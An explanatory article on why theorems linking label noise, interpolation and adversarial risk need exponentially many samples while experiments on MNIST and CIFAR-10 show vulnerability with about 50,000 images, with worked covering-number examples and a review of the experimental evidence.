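# Why theory requires exponentially many samples to guarantee adversarial risk that experiments find with far fewer

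## What are adversarial risk, label noise and interpolation, and what is the puzzle?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. For example, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a picture of a school bus that a network labeled an ostrich after a very small change to the pixels.

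Wrong labels in the training data are one suspected cause of adversarial risk. A model that reproduces a wrong label is wrong at that training point, so an attacker can cause an error by moving a nearby input onto it. With enough wrong labels, most inputs are close enough to such a point for this to work. Theorists have proved this for every model that fits its noisy training set exactly, but the proof requires a number of training examples exponential in the number of input dimensions, whereas experiments find heavy damage with about 50,000 images.

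### The setting

In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022), an input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Inputs come at random from an input distribution μ, which gives the probability of each region of the input space. The true labelling f\* is a function that maps each input to its correct label, 0 or 1. A model f also maps inputs to labels, and its ordinary test error is the probability that f(x) differs from f\*(x) for a random x.

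The attacker may move an input by at most the attack radius ρ, measured in some norm, which is a rule for the length of a change. Work on images often uses the maximum norm, where the length of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker may then alter every pixel, each by at most ρ, and the points within reach of x form a cube of side 2ρ. Under the Euclidean norm they form a round ball. (Mathematicians say "ball" in both cases.) The adversarial risk of f is

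R_ρ(f) = Pr over x from μ [ there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ρ and f(z) ≠ f\*(x) ].

At ρ = 0, adversarial risk is the ordinary test error. For larger ρ, it includes every input that the attacker can alter to make the model misclassify it, so a model that errs only in a tiny region can still have a large adversarial risk if most inputs lie close to that region.

The formula compares f(z), the model's answer at the altered point, with the true label of the original input x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares this definition with two others in use. One compares f(z) with the true label of z, and the other compares f(z) with f(x). All three agree when the model is right about x and the true label is constant across the ball around x, but they can differ near a boundary between the true classes. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true label switches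 at 0.5, and ρ = 0.05. Then even the true labelling has an adversarial risk of 0.1 under the formula above, because a tenth of all inputs lie within 0.05 of the switch.

The training set consists of m inputs drawn independently from μ, each with a label. Label noise means that some of these labels are wrong. Uniform noise flips each label independently with probability η, so about ηm of them are wrong. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in two standard data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Paleka and Sanyal report that when human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 for another study, with a majority vote among three people per image, about 9% of the resulting labels were wrong. People make more mistakes on odd-looking images, so human label noise is not uniform.

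A model interpolates if it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks routinely do this under standard training. Their test error often stays small anyway, contrary to what classical statistics would predict, and researchers call this benign overfitting. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that it happens in two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on two well-separated clusters of points, with a constant fraction η of the labels wrong. They measure error against noisy test labels, so even a perfect model would have an error of about η. If the noise is uniform, the same network's error against the true labels tends to zero.

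Their theorem requires the input dimension d to grow at least as fast as the square of m. For 50,000 training images that would mean billions of dimensions, but an MNIST image has only 784. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all of the theory on neural networks similarly requires d to significantly exceed m. Evidence for benign overfitting on ordinary image data is therefore mostly experimental, and the proofs apply only to rather different data.

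### Ten wrong labels in one dimension and in ten

A small example shows how test error and adversarial risk can differ. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true label is 0 everywhere, and ρ = 0.05. Of 1,000 training samples, 10 have the wrong label 1. A model that outputs 1 at exactly those ten points and 0 everywhere else fits the whole training set. This isolated-point interpolator has zero test error, because a random input has zero probability of being one of the ten points.

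The model's adversarial risk is high, at about 65%. Every input within 0.05 of a wrongly labeled point is vulnerable, so each of these points makes an interval of length 0.1 vulnerable. Ignoring the edges, a random input falls outside one such interval with probability 0.9 and outside all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. No other interpolating model can have a lower adversarial risk on these data, since it must also answer 1 at the same ten points.

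Now let the inputs be uniform on a ten-dimensional unit cube and keep everything else the same, measuring distance in the maximum norm. Each wrong label exposes a cube of side 0.1, with volume 0.1¹⁰, so ten wrong labels expose one billionth of the unit cube. Exposing 65% again would take about 10 billion wrong labels, or about a trillion training samples at the same 1% noise rate.

The covering number N, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain a set, measures this growth. The useful radius here is ρ/2, because any two points in such a ball are at most ρ apart, so a single wrong label in the ball exposes every point in it to attack. With ρ/2 = 0.025, the interval has N = 20 and the ten-dimensional cube has N = 20¹⁰, about ten trillion.

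The isolated-point interpolator is a mathematical device that nobody would expect ordinary training to produce. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, also interpolates. In the ten-dimensional example, each training point determines the label of a thousandth of the cube on average, so the ten wrong labels cause errors on about 1% of the cube even without an attack. The adversarial risk is therefore at least about 1%, some ten million times the isolated-point interpolator's risk on the same data. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model class and its training method to choose some interpolating functions over others. In high dimensions, it can evidently affect adversarial risk far more than the number of wrong labels does.

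In published theory, whether interpolation harms adversarial risk depends on the data and the strength of the attack. For regression, where the model predicts a number, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that no estimator that fits the data closely enough can attain the best possible adversarial risk. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a contrasting 2023 result by Chen and colleagues on linear classifiers that learn from attacked versions of their training inputs. When the data come from a mixture of clusters and the attacks are moderate, these classifiers can overfit and still come close to the best possible risk.

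### Two questions called "sample complexity"

The puzzle concerns how many samples guarantee that an interpolating model is *not* robust. Researchers use the term "sample complexity" for a different number, which is how many samples a learner needs to produce a robust model. Results about sample complexity are easy to mistake for answers to the puzzle.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, one per class. At the spread they chose, one labelled sample is enough to train a classifier with 1% test error. Against an attacker who can move each input a small constant distance in the maximum norm, the requirement rises to about √d samples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the algorithm. The model has no label noise; the extra samples are needed to estimate the cluster centres more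 precisely.

Sample bounds for general model classes are usually stated in terms of the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Until 2026 the best general bound for robust learning was exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced it to a linear bound. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently showed that robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. This is consistent with the Gaussian result. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so their worst-case requirement is proportional to d, and the requirement on a particular distribution can rise from one sample to √d without exceeding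 it.

Gourdeau showed that robust learning can still require exponentially many samples, even for a very simple class of rules. The inputs are made of bits, and each rule answers 1 when every bit in some chosen set is 1. Learning these rules robustly takes a number of samples at least exponential in the number of bits the attacker may flip. The proof uses the stricter definition, in which the model must match the true label of the altered input, and the exponential growth does not come from wrong training labels.

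Extra samples help a learner that may ignore suspicious labels. But when a model must fit every label, extra samples at a fixed noise rate also bring more wrong labels, each of which exposes another ball to attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri's positive result is therefore compatible with a theorem that guarantees adversarial risk for all interpolating models, because their learner doesn't have to fit the wrong labels.

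### The puzzle

Paleka and Sanyal proved that, if the inputs lie in a bounded region, every interpolating model has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4 once the number of samples m exceeds roughly N/η, up to a logarithmic factor, where η is the label noise rate. For MNIST with ρ = 0.2, they estimate that this requires more than 10⁷⁸⁴ samples. The estimate is loose, since their formula for N, (1/ρ)ᵈ, gives about 10⁵⁴⁸, but no data set will ever approach either number. In experiments with about 50,000 images, Sanyal and colleagues had already found that adversarial error climbs steeply as the share of wrong labels rises, while ordinary test error climbs much more slowly. If images lay uniformly in the 784-dimensional cube, an isolated-point interpolator would have an adversarial risk below 10⁻³⁰⁷ even if all 50,000 labels were wrong.

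An evaluator who finds that a network trained on noisy labels is vulnerable to attack cannot cite the theorem as the reason, because real training sets are hundreds of orders of magnitude too small to meet its condition. Failing to meet the condition does not show that the network is safe, either. The guarantee threshold is the training-set size from which *every* interpolating model must be vulnerable, and below it some may be robust while others are not. The measurements are also more likely to understate the risk than to exaggerate it, because an attack program can fail to find a harmful alteration of an image even when one exists.

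Something outside the theorem must therefore explain the measured risk, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If image data are so concentrated that 50,000 samples already cover most of them densely, any model that fits the wrong labels will have high adversarial risk, and the only remedies are to correct those labels or avoid fitting them. If instead the network's inductive bias spreads each wrong label over a large region, a different training method might fit the same labels with much lower adversarial risk.

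## Why does the general guarantee need exponentially many samples?

A proof that covers every interpolating model can use only the fact that the model gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled training point. The proof must therefore show that a large share of inputs have a mislabelled training point within the attack radius. In high dimensions, the region within that radius of a point fills so little of the space that this takes an enormous training set. The argument was first made for unlimited data. Later work gave a sample size, at first under restrictive assumptions about the data and then under almost none.

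### Errors become dense as the data grow

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) tries to explain benign overfitting. One model it analyses takes a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest training points, with weights that grow without limit as the input approaches a training point. Very close to a mislabelled point, the wrong label dominates the average, but a little farther away the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh it. Each mislabelled point is therefore surrounded by a small region of errors, and the total probability of these regions tends to zero as the training set grows.

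The basins also spread through the whole input space. Suppose the inputs have a positive density everywhere in a closed, bounded region, and every location has some chance of receiving a wrong label. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for any distance ε and any confidence level below 100%, if the training set is large enough, every point in the region lies within 2ε of a misclassified point with at least that confidence. Random changes to an input will then rarely cause an error, because the basins have so little volume, but there is an error near every input for an attacker to find.

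The proof covers the region with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each ball has positive probability, so each new sample has some chance of landing in it with a wrong label. With enough samples, every ball contains a mislabelled training point, so every point in the region is within 2ε of one. The argument doesn't use the model's behaviour between training points, so it applies to all interpolating models, however small their basins. Basin sizes can differ greatly. Belkin and colleagues compared two interpolating rules on a simplex, the d-dimensional analogue of a triangle, with a wrong label at one corner. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 1/d of the simplex, while a rule that interpolates linearly between the corners misclassifies only 1/2ᵈ, less than a thousandth in ten dimensions.

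The theorem doesn't specify how many samples are "large enough". If the noise is uniform with rate η and the least likely ball has probability p, the proof needs roughly log(N)/(ηp) samples, where N is the number of balls. The assumptions allow p to be tiny, because a distribution may put almost no probability in some part of the region where the theorem still requires a wrong label.

A misclassified point near an input does not always make that input vulnerable. Suppose x has true label 0, and a training point z just across the class boundary has true label 1 but is mislabeled 0. An interpolating model predicts 0 at z, which is the correct label for x, so moving x to z does not help the attacker. A bound on adversarial risk therefore requires mislabeled points near each input and on the same side of the boundary as that input.

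### A sample size for data that fall into suitable balls

Sanyal and colleagues supplied both a sample size and a condition on the classes. They used balls of radius ρ and an attack radius of 2ρ, which become ρ/2 and ρ in the notation used here. Suppose there are k balls of radius ρ/2 with the following properties:

- Together the balls contain at least a share c₁ of the input distribution.
- Each ball has probability at least c₂/k, for some c₂ no larger than c₁.
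- All points in the same ball have the same true label.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the noise is uniform with rate η and

m ≥ (k / (ηc₂)) · log(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating model has an adversarial risk of at least c₁. (Logarithms are natural throughout, and δ is the chance that an unlucky training set makes the guarantee fail.)

A random sample lands in a given ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/k. The probability that none of the m samples does so is at most (1 − ηc₂/k)ᵐ, which is below exp(−ηc₂m/k), and at the stated sample size this is at most δ/k. Summing over the k balls gives a total failure probability of at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training point z. The model answers wrongly at z, and any input x in the same ball has the same true label as z and lies within ρ of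 it, so the attacker can cause an error by moving x to z.

The dimension d does not appear in this bound, and the required sample can be very small. For example, if two equally likely classes each form a cluster that fits inside a single ball, then k = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 74 samples are enough to make every input vulnerable, in any number of dimensions. Sanyal and colleagues mention well-separated clusters of this kind as an easy case. However, the attack is strong, because a radius as wide as a whole cluster lets the attacker turn any member of a class into any other. With handwritten digits, the attacker could redraw one person's 3 as another person's.

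Paleka and Sanyal objected that there is no clear reason why real data, or even MNIST, should fall into such balls. Simple artificial data can violate the conditions too. If the inputs are uniform on a square and the true label switches at the vertical midline, any ball that straddles the midline contains both classes. If the distribution is uneven instead, the least likely ball determines c₂, and a single rare ball can raise the required sample size arbitrarily. One could leave that ball out of the collection, but would then have to show that the remaining balls still hold enough of the data.

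### A guarantee for every input distribution

Theorem 2 of Paleka and Sanyal removes the need for a suitable collection of balls. Let C be any closed, bounded region with positive probability μ(C), and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. With uniform label noise of rate η, if

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating model has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. Corollary 3 is the case in which all inputs lie in C, so that μ(C) = 1 and the guaranteed risk is 1/4.

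The proof first splits C into two parts by true label. At least one part, A, has at least half of C's probability, so μ(A) ≥ μ(C)/2. The proof keeps A and ignores the other part. All points in A have the same true label, which avoids the problem at class boundaries.

The N balls that cover C also cover A. Write Aᵢ for the part of A inside the i-th ball. Some of these pieces may be very improbable, and waiting for a wrong label in each of them could take arbitrarily long. The proof therefore keeps only the heavy pieces, those with

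μ(Aᵢ) ≥ μ(A)/(2N).

If μ(A) were 1, this cutoff would be 1/(2N), half the probability of an average piece when the pieces do not overlap. There are at most N discarded pieces, each with probability below μ(A)/(2N), so their total probability is less than μ(A)/2. The heavy pieces therefore contain at least half of A's probability, which is at least μ(C)/4. This step is called the heavy-ball lemma. It works for any distribution because the total probability of only N very improbable pieces is small.

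The next step resembles the coupon-collector problem, in which each purchase brings one of N coupons at random and a collector needs about N log N purchases to own them all. Here the coupons are the heavy pieces, and a sample collects one by landing in it with a wrong label. For a given heavy piece, this happens with probability at least

ημ(A)/(2N) ≥ ημ(C)/(4N)

per sample. All m samples miss that piece with probability at most exp(−ημ(C)m/(4N)). There are at most N heavy pieces, so the chance that any of them is missed is at most N times this quantity. It is no larger than δ once

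m ≥ (4N / (μ(C)η)) · log(N/δ),

and the sample size in the theorem is more than twice that.

Any input x in a heavy piece shares that piece with a mislabelled training point z. The two points lie in one ball of radius ρ/2, so they are at most ρ apart, and they have the same true label. An interpolating model reproduces the wrong label at z, so x is vulnerable. The heavy pieces therefore consist entirely of vulnerable inputs, and they have probability at least μ(C)/4, which proves the theorem.

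The random event in this argument depends only on the training set. Once every heavy piece contains a wrong label, the conclusion holds for every interpolating model, including one designed afterwards with full knowledge of the data and the true labels. The noise doesn't have to be uniform, as long as each heavy piece has a noise rate of at least η. If human annotators make nearly all their mistakes on rare, odd-looking images, the rate in the heavy pieces may be far below the overall rate, and the threshold rises accordingly.

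The theorem can be strengthened without more samples. Its proof discards the less probable class, which can lose up to half of C. Suppose we instead split each ball by class, which gives at most 2N pieces, and keep the pieces with probability at least μ(C)/(8N). The discarded pieces have total probability less than μ(C)/4. At the theorem's sample size, the probability that a given kept piece contains no mislabeled training point is at most δ/(2N), so with probability at least 1 − δ every kept piece contains one. This raises the guaranteed adversarial risk from μ(C)/4 to 3μ(C)/4, but the required sample size is still proportional to N log N.

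### The threshold in two dimensions and in 784

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube, with distance in the maximum norm, ρ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A ball of radius ρ/2 = 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2. Five of these fit along each edge, so a grid of 5ᵈ small cubes covers the unit cube. Fewer cannot cover it, because each has volume 1/5ᵈ. So N = 5ᵈ, and the guarantee threshold is 80 · 5ᵈ · log(40 · 5ᵈ).

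| Input dimensions d | Balls needed, N = 5ᵈ | Guarantee threshold, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 2,100 |
| 2 | 25 | about 13,800 |
| 3 | 125 | about 85,200 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 2.9 million |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 784 (size of an MNIST image) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | about 10⁵⁵³ |
| 3,072 (size of a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10²¹⁴⁷ | about 10²¹⁵³ |

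In two dimensions, the theorem overstates the number of samples needed by only a modest factor. Suppose again that the true label switches at the vertical midline of the square. The midline cuts five of the grid's 25 small squares in half, leaving 20 whole squares of probability 0.04 and ten halves of probability 0.02. By the same union bound, about 2,700 samples put a wrong label in all 30 pieces with 95% probability. Every input is then vulnerable, whereas the theorem requires 13,800 samples to guarantee a risk of only 1/4.

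Savings of that size make little difference as d grows. With 50,000 uniform samples, the theorem applies in two dimensions but not in three. The sharper condition from the proof above, which replaces 8N with 4N and log(2N/δ) with log(N/δ), needs about 39,000 samples in three dimensions and about 236,000 in four, so with 50,000 samples it extends the guarantee by only one dimension.

The logarithm can go too, if the guarantee does not have to cover every heavy piece. When wrong labels fall evenly on N pieces of equal probability, the share of pieces still without one is about exp(−ηm/N), so half the pieces have a wrong label once ηm reaches about 0.7N. The threshold would still be of order N/η, and in 784 dimensions the factor N alone is about 10⁵⁴⁸. (Whether some quite different proof could avoid N is a separate question.)

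Paleka and Sanyal's larger MNIST figure, 10⁷⁸⁴, comes from counting the maximum-norm balls of radius r = 0.1 needed to cover the unit cube, which they approximate as (1/r)ᵈ. But a ball of radius r is a cube of side 2r, so the exact count is (1/0.2)ᵈ = 5ᵈ. The approximation is too high by a factor of two per dimension, or 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ in total. The correction makes no practical difference, because both counts far exceed the 50,000 images in the data set. Paleka and Sanyal remarked on a poster about the work that the size of the required data set may be exponential in the dimension.

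A larger attack radius does not make the guarantee useful on the full cube. For any ρ below 1, a ball of radius ρ/2 has a side shorter than 1 and can contain at most one of the cube's 2ᵈ corners. So N is at least 2⁷⁸⁴, again about 10²³⁶, until ρ reaches 1 and the attacker can replace any image with any other. At ρ = 0.5, the attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey. Whatever label the model gives grey, every input with a different true label is then vulnerable, even if the training set has no wrong labels.

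Switching to the Euclidean norm does not help either. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³, so covering the unit cube takes at least 10⁶⁵³ balls, even for an attack radius of 2.

These numbers assume that C is the whole cube. The theorem allows any region, and the covering number depends on the region's shape, not on the number of coordinates used to describe it. Inputs spread along one edge of the 784-dimensional cube would need only five balls, so the threshold would be 2,100 samples, as in the table's first row. A small region that needs few balls can also lower the threshold, provided it holds enough of the probability, because the guaranteed risk is a fixed fraction of μ(C).

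The same geometry limits a recent bound for regression. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, each training response is the true value plus random Gaussian noise, and the inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and below. The risk is the average, over inputs x, of the largest squared error an attacker can cause by moving x. Up to constant factors, exact interpolation adds one term to the lowest risk any method can achieve. This term is the average, over x, of the largest squared noise value among the training points within the attack radius of x, or zero where there are no such points.

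In low dimensions, attack balls soon contain many training points as the sample grows, so the largest noise value in a ball tends to grow too. More data then make even the best interpolating estimator less robust, while an estimator that is allowed to smooth over the noise improves. The paper calls this the "curse of sample size". But with 50,000 uniform inputs in 784 dimensions and ρ = 0.2 in the maximum norm, a random input almost never has a training point in its attack ball, so the added term almost vanishes. The paper also shows that some interpolating estimators attain the bound, up to constant factors. So in regression too, fitting the data exactly does not by itself force a noticeable loss of robustness at this sample size.

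## What do experiments find at ordinary training-set sizes?

Trained networks lose a great deal of robustness when they fit wrong labels. If images filled the pixel cube evenly, a model could fit every wrong label in a set of 50,000 and lose almost none. Sanyal and colleagues measured the loss in trained networks on an artificial task built from two digits, on all of MNIST, and on CIFAR-10.

They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search program. PGD starts at a test image and computes how the network's loss, a numerical measure of its error, changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ρ. The attack succeeds if the network mislabels the altered image after a set number of these steps. The measured adversarial error is the share of test images on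 which the attack succeeds. All the noise experiments below use the maximum norm.

### Two digits with added noise

For the artificial task, Sanyal and colleagues picked one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They made each example by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel of one of these images. They drew 4,000 training examples, flipped a share η of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. The attack used 400 PGD steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness scale.

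At σ² = 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones. It did not fit the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At σ² = 0.5, the network used the pixel noise to tell the copies apart and fitted every label. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose more.

In the middle case, σ² = 0.3, the network did not fit the wrong labels at low noise rates, and test and adversarial error were both zero. Once it began to fit them, adversarial error rose rapidly while test error stayed very low. Sanyal and colleagues saw the same pattern at σ² = 1 in an earlier version of the experiment.

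The experimenters chose the input distribution, so we can calculate how much of this damage the wrong labels make unavoidable. Two noisy copies of the same digit differ in each pixel by a Gaussian amount with variance 2σ². At σ² = 0.3, this difference is within the attack radius with probability about 0.25. One copy is within reach of the other only if this holds for all 784 pixels, which has probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁶. Even if all 4,000 labels were wrong, they would add less than 10⁻⁴⁶² to the adversarial risk of an isolated-point interpolator. This assumes that pixels may leave the normal brightness range, but clipping them would still leave the number negligible, though higher. The rise in adversarial error must therefore come from what the network does between the training points.

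Sanyal and colleagues instead saw support for the covering argument, in which the attacker moves an input towards a mislabelled neighbour. They projected the activity of the network's last hidden layer onto two dimensions and found that most of the altered 0s that the network took for 1s lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1. But these images are close only in the network's internal representation. By the calculation above, a test image and a mislabelled image of the same digit differ by more than the attack radius in about three-quarters of their pixels. PGD therefore cannot have reached the mislabelled image and must have found a different one that the network represents in much the same way.

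In the projections, far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160, when it had fitted both. Stopping training early therefore reduces adversarial error on this task, and Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers have found early stopping useful as a defence.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

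For the full MNIST experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They chose a share η of the training images at random and gave each a random class. With ten classes, about a tenth of these random labels are right by chance, so about 0.9η of the training labels are wrong. They attacked the network using PGD with 20 steps of size 0.01, at several attack radii. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with three standard image networks, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19.

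On both data sets, adversarial error at a given radius rose sharply as η increased, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. On the CIFAR-10 curves for DenseNet121, adversarial error reached 80% at ρ = 0.004 with η = 0.1, and at ρ = 0.001 with η = 0.7. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps between brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Covering the 3,072-dimensional cube at an attack radius of 0.004 would take more than 10⁷³⁶⁶ balls. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the covering argument could account for both points on the curves only if the data had fewer than two dimensions, which they consider unrealistic.

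The point at η = 0.7 needs caution because more than half of the training labels are wrong, and a network that fits them will probably make many ordinary mistakes too. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) injected random labels into CIFAR-10 and tracked the accuracy of ResNets on held-out images during training. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply. At a noise rate of 20%, widening the network did not change its best accuracy but improved its accuracy at the end of training.

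Overfitting on noisy CIFAR-10 is therefore not entirely benign even without attacks. Adversarial error includes ordinary error, so part of the rise in the adversarial curve is the rise in the test curve. The gap between the two curves is the damage specific to attacks. The point at η = 0.1 is better evidence of that damage because far fewer labels are wrong there.

### What a measured adversarial error means

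In the MNIST experiment, 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting value in the search, so at larger radii PGD may not search the whole permitted cube and may miss a harmful alteration. The measured error is therefore a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, apart from chance variation in the choice of test images. A weak attack can't explain the gap between experiment and theory, because a stronger attack could only widen it.

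PGD would fail completely on an isolated-point interpolator. Such a model's output is constant around almost every input, so PGD has no slope to follow, and the mislabelled points are too small to hit by accident. In the one-dimensional example with ten wrong labels, PGD would find an adversarial error of zero, although the true risk is about 65%. The theorem covers every interpolating model, so it has to count vulnerabilities that PGD cannot find. When PGD succeeds on a trained network, it has found a region of errors large enough to enter and a slope that leads there. Both depend on the shape of the learned function, which the covering argument ignores.

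Comparisons between two networks are less reliable than the individual measurements. The measured rise in adversarial error from η = 0 to η = 0.1 is a difference between two lower bounds, so it can exceed the true rise if fitting wrong labels makes a network's errors easier for PGD to find. This is less of a concern in the two-digit task, where 400 steps of PGD found no errors before the network began to fit the noise. On CIFAR-10, the comparison would need to be repeated with several different attacks.

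Networks trained without injected noise are already vulnerable, so only the rise above that baseline can be due to the injected labels. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of images at η = 0 and on 80% at η = 0.1. Then the noise accounts for 30 percentage points, and the other 50 have some other cause. If the attack already succeeds on nearly every image at η = 0, the experiment can't show an effect of noise at that radius, even if the effect would be large at a smaller one.

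Sanyal and colleagues say that label noise is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, and that removing the wrong labels does not make a network robust. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain some mislabelled images, so even the baseline has a little label noise. Another of their experiments points to a cause unrelated to wrong labels. CIFAR-100 sorts its images into 100 fine classes, which are grouped into broader ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet50 on the broad classes directly and another on the fine classes, then added up the second network's outputs within each broad class. Both networks did the same task on the same images, but the one trained on fine classes had a lower adversarial error at every radius tested. They attribute the difference to the features that finer labels lead a network to learn.

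### Adversarial training leaves some labels unfitted

Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions, so that the network learns to give each image's assigned label throughout the ball of radius ρ around it. If a mislabelled image lies within 2ρ of a correctly labelled one from its true class, the two balls overlap, and the network can't give both labels in the overlap. We would therefore expect adversarial training to leave some wrong labels unfitted.

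Sanyal and colleagues tested this on MNIST with random labels on 15% of the training set. An ordinary convolutional network fitted every label. A network adversarially trained with an attack radius of 0.3 failed to fit the labels of 997 training examples, 994 of which were mislabelled.

Random labels on 15% of 50,000 images produce about 6,750 wrong ones, so on these figures the adversarially trained network still fitted about 85% of these wrong labels. (With MNIST's full 60,000 training images, the share would be slightly higher.) Adversarial training can therefore reproduce thousands of wrong labels, as one would expect if most mislabelled images are too far from their neighbours for the balls to overlap. Sanyal and colleagues do not give this network's adversarial error.

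They also looked at wrong labels already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither adversarial training nor a related method called TRADES fitted any of the mislabelled images they display, whereas ordinary training fitted them all. However, they had checked all the robust models' training errors by hand. If they found the mislabelled images that way, the robust models had necessarily failed to fit them, and the result doesn't show how many other wrong labels those models did fit. Paleka and Sanyal cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues as later confirmation, describing it as showing that adversarial training does not memorise label noise. The MNIST count suggests that this may be a matter of degree.

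Robust training also leaves correct labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks measured in the Euclidean norm:

| | Ordinary training | Attack radius 0.25 | Attack radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Accuracy on test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

They found that many of the lost examples, which ordinary training fitted and adversarial training did not, were unusual members of their class, such as a rare kind of cat. They measured this with a training example's memorisation score, which is the probability that a network gives the example its training label after training on the full set, minus the same probability when that one example is left out. A typical cat scores near zero because the network can learn to classify it from the other cats, while an odd-looking cat scores high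 because the network gets it right only after training on it. The lost examples had higher scores than their classes as a whole. A rare but correctly labelled image looks much like a mislabelled one, since few other training images support its label. When adversarial training fails to fit the rare images, the network also misclassifies test images that resemble them, which is part of why robust training lowers test accuracy.

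### More data at the same noise rate

The experiments so far vary the noise rate and keep the training-set size fixed. Varying the size at a fixed noise rate would test the covering argument. For an isolated-point interpolator, adversarial risk depends only on the number of wrong labels, ηm, so 50,000 images with 10% noise should give the same risk as 500,000 with 1%. Adding data at a fixed noise rate should therefore steadily increase the risk. A trained network might behave differently, because the extra correct labels could confine the errors around each wrong label to a smaller region.

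Existing work on data-set size mostly concerns ordinary accuracy. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 lost accuracy as the share of wrong labels grew. A vision transformer trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs became slightly more accurate, even with 50% incorrect labels. The paper attributes this gain to extra training compute.

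That result may not be benign overfitting, because a network can also stay accurate by not fitting the wrong labels. Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the common 90, and its test loss got worse as it fitted more of the training set. They suspect the cause is mislabelled and ambiguous images already in ImageNet. Neither experiment measured adversarial error, so neither shows how it changes as the training set grows.

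*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports on three kinds of network trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, with 20% to 100% of the labels assigned at random. The networks' preference for low-frequency features, the broad shapes and gradual shading that small perturbations disturb least, weakened as the labels got noisier. This fits the finding that noise makes networks easier to attack. But the experiment measured which features the networks use and did not test them against attacks, and when every label is random there is no reason for a network to prefer one feature over another.

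### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

Random label errors are convenient for experiments, but most wrong labels in real data sets come from people. Paleka and Sanyal compared the two kinds of error using the relabelled version of CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, which has about 9% wrong labels, and a similar version of CIFAR-100, which has about 40%. For each data set, they trained three ResNet34 networks until they interpolated: one on the original labels, one on the human labels, and one on labels with uniform noise at the same rate as the human errors. They then attacked all three with PGD.

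On both data sets, the network trained on uniform noise had a higher adversarial error than the one trained on human labels. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Both networks trained on noisy labels had fitted about 4,500 wrong labels out of 50,000, so the number of wrong labels cannot explain the difference between them.

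Paleka and Sanyal think the explanation is where the errors fall. Many image collections have a long tail, meaning a large number of subgroups that each contain few images. People make more mistakes on unfamiliar images, so their errors gather in the tail, where few other inputs are close enough to be affected. In support, they show that the CIFAR-10 images people mislabelled have higher memorisation scores on average than other images. This is good evidence only if the scores were computed with the original labels. A wrong label is hard to predict from the other images even when the image is typical, so scores computed with the human labels would be high in any case.

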